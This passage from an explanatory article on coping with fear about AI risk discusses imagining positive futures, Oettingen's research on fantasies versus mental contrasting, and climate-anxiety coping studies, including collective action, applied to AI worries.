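| Afterwards | They discuss what the patient learned, and repeat the exercise | Nothing planned |

Duleba lets her grief rise and fall, then looks after herself, which shows that some people can do something like this safely alone. But someone who already has panic attacks, traumatic memories or thoughts of suicide shouldn't try imagining scenes of mass death without professional help.

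### Should people picture paradise instead?

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose greatest worry is superintelligent AI, argues that everyone who fears doom should also imagine the future they are fighting for. While taking a course on AI strategy, the writer at first dismissed utopias as a distraction. They now give four reasons to take them seriously:

- People who think only about extinction may miss other disasters, such as an AI that locks in today's moral mistakes for ever.
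- Picturing a good life reveals what you care about. The writer imagined a world where AI did all the work, and noticed how much they wanted to contribute something.
- A positive aim can suggest new strategies. "Stop AI from concentrating power" gave the writer fewer ideas than "give everyone access to AI".
- Hope is a healthier source of motivation than dread, and may prevent burnout.

The suggested exercise is to imagine a week of a happy life 20 years from now. The first three reasons for doing this are about thinking clearly, and anyone can judge them by trying the exercise. Psychologists have tested the claim about motivation, and the results are less encouraging.

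Gabriele Oettingen has spent decades comparing positive *expectations*, the belief that something good will happen, with positive *fantasies*, pleasant daydreams about it. In a 1991 study with Thomas Wadden, women on a weight-loss programme who expected to succeed lost more weight over a year, while those with the most positive daydreams lost less. The women weren't randomly assigned their daydreams, so something else may explain the difference. But in experiments with Heather Barry Kappes, published in 2011, people told to fantasise about an ideal future had less energy than others. In one, students who daydreamed about a wonderful week ahead then got less done. Perhaps the daydream gave them some of the satisfaction of success before they had worked for it.

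In another set of experiments, closer to the subject of AI, Kappes, Oettingen and Eesha Sharma found that people who had imagined the ideal solution to a crisis became less willing to help when helping required a lot of money, time or effort. Their willingness to agree to small requests was not affected in the same way. Someone who has just spent ten minutes imagining an AI paradise might therefore still sign a petition, but be less inclined to change career.

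Oettingen's remedy is *mental contrasting*. A person pictures the future they want and then immediately pictures the main obstacle in themselves or their situation. In one experiment, students at a German vocational school did this about improving at mathematics. Two weeks later, teachers reported that those with good reason to expect success had worked harder than similar students who had only fantasised or only thought about obstacles. Later versions add a plan for when the obstacle appears. Colin might picture himself helping to pass a law on AI testing, then recognise that he spends all his free time reading the news. He might decide that if he reaches for his phone after eleven, he will put it in the kitchen and write to his representative on Saturday.

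Mental contrasting raises effort mainly in people who think they can succeed, while those who expect to fail tend to give up on the goal. Someone who thinks phoning Congress is pointless might do less after the exercise. That can be healthy if it frees them from a hopeless plan, but it wouldn't help a campaigner who wants them to call.

### Coping in company

Researchers have studied coping with climate change for longer than coping with AI. Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, distinguishes three ways young people cope with climate change. Some play down the threat. Some use *problem-focused coping*, which means looking for things they can do. Others use *meaning-focused coping*, in which they face the problem but also find reasons for hope, for example by remembering that people now take it more seriously, or by trusting scientists and environmental groups to help.

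In a 2012 study of nearly 300 Swedish 12-year-olds, Ojala found that children who played down climate change did less about it, while those who focused on solving the problem did more but tended to feel worse. Meaning-focused coping, such as finding reasons for hope, was associated with both more engagement and greater wellbeing. Among the children who focused most on solving the problem, those who also used meaning-focused coping had fewer negative feelings. A questionnaire can't show what caused what, and cheerful children may find hope more easily. But the results count against the idea that people have to feel bad to act.

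This kind of hope is harder to find for AI. A child can trust that climate scientists understand the problem and want to solve it, but some AI experts are building the systems they fear. A person could still take comfort that more people are working on safety, or that a politically divided public largely supports testing. That comfort would be false if they concluded that someone else was bound to solve the problem.

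A 2022 study of 284 American students by Sarah Schwartz and colleagues found that those with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with a group, but not among those who took individual action, such as recycling. The link between climate anxiety and general anxiety was no weaker among students who took collective action. Students who were already depressed may have been less likely to join a group.

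Company may help because it relieves loneliness, because a group can achieve more than one person, or because regular meetings provide an outlet for worry. The closest example from AI concerns jobs. Kat Lyons, an animation artist who told Scientific American that the spread of AI images felt "really scary", felt more secure and hopeful through working with a union. Unlike a union, a group that campaigns against extinction has no contract to negotiate. It may wait years for a victory, and its members may frighten one another if they discuss little else.
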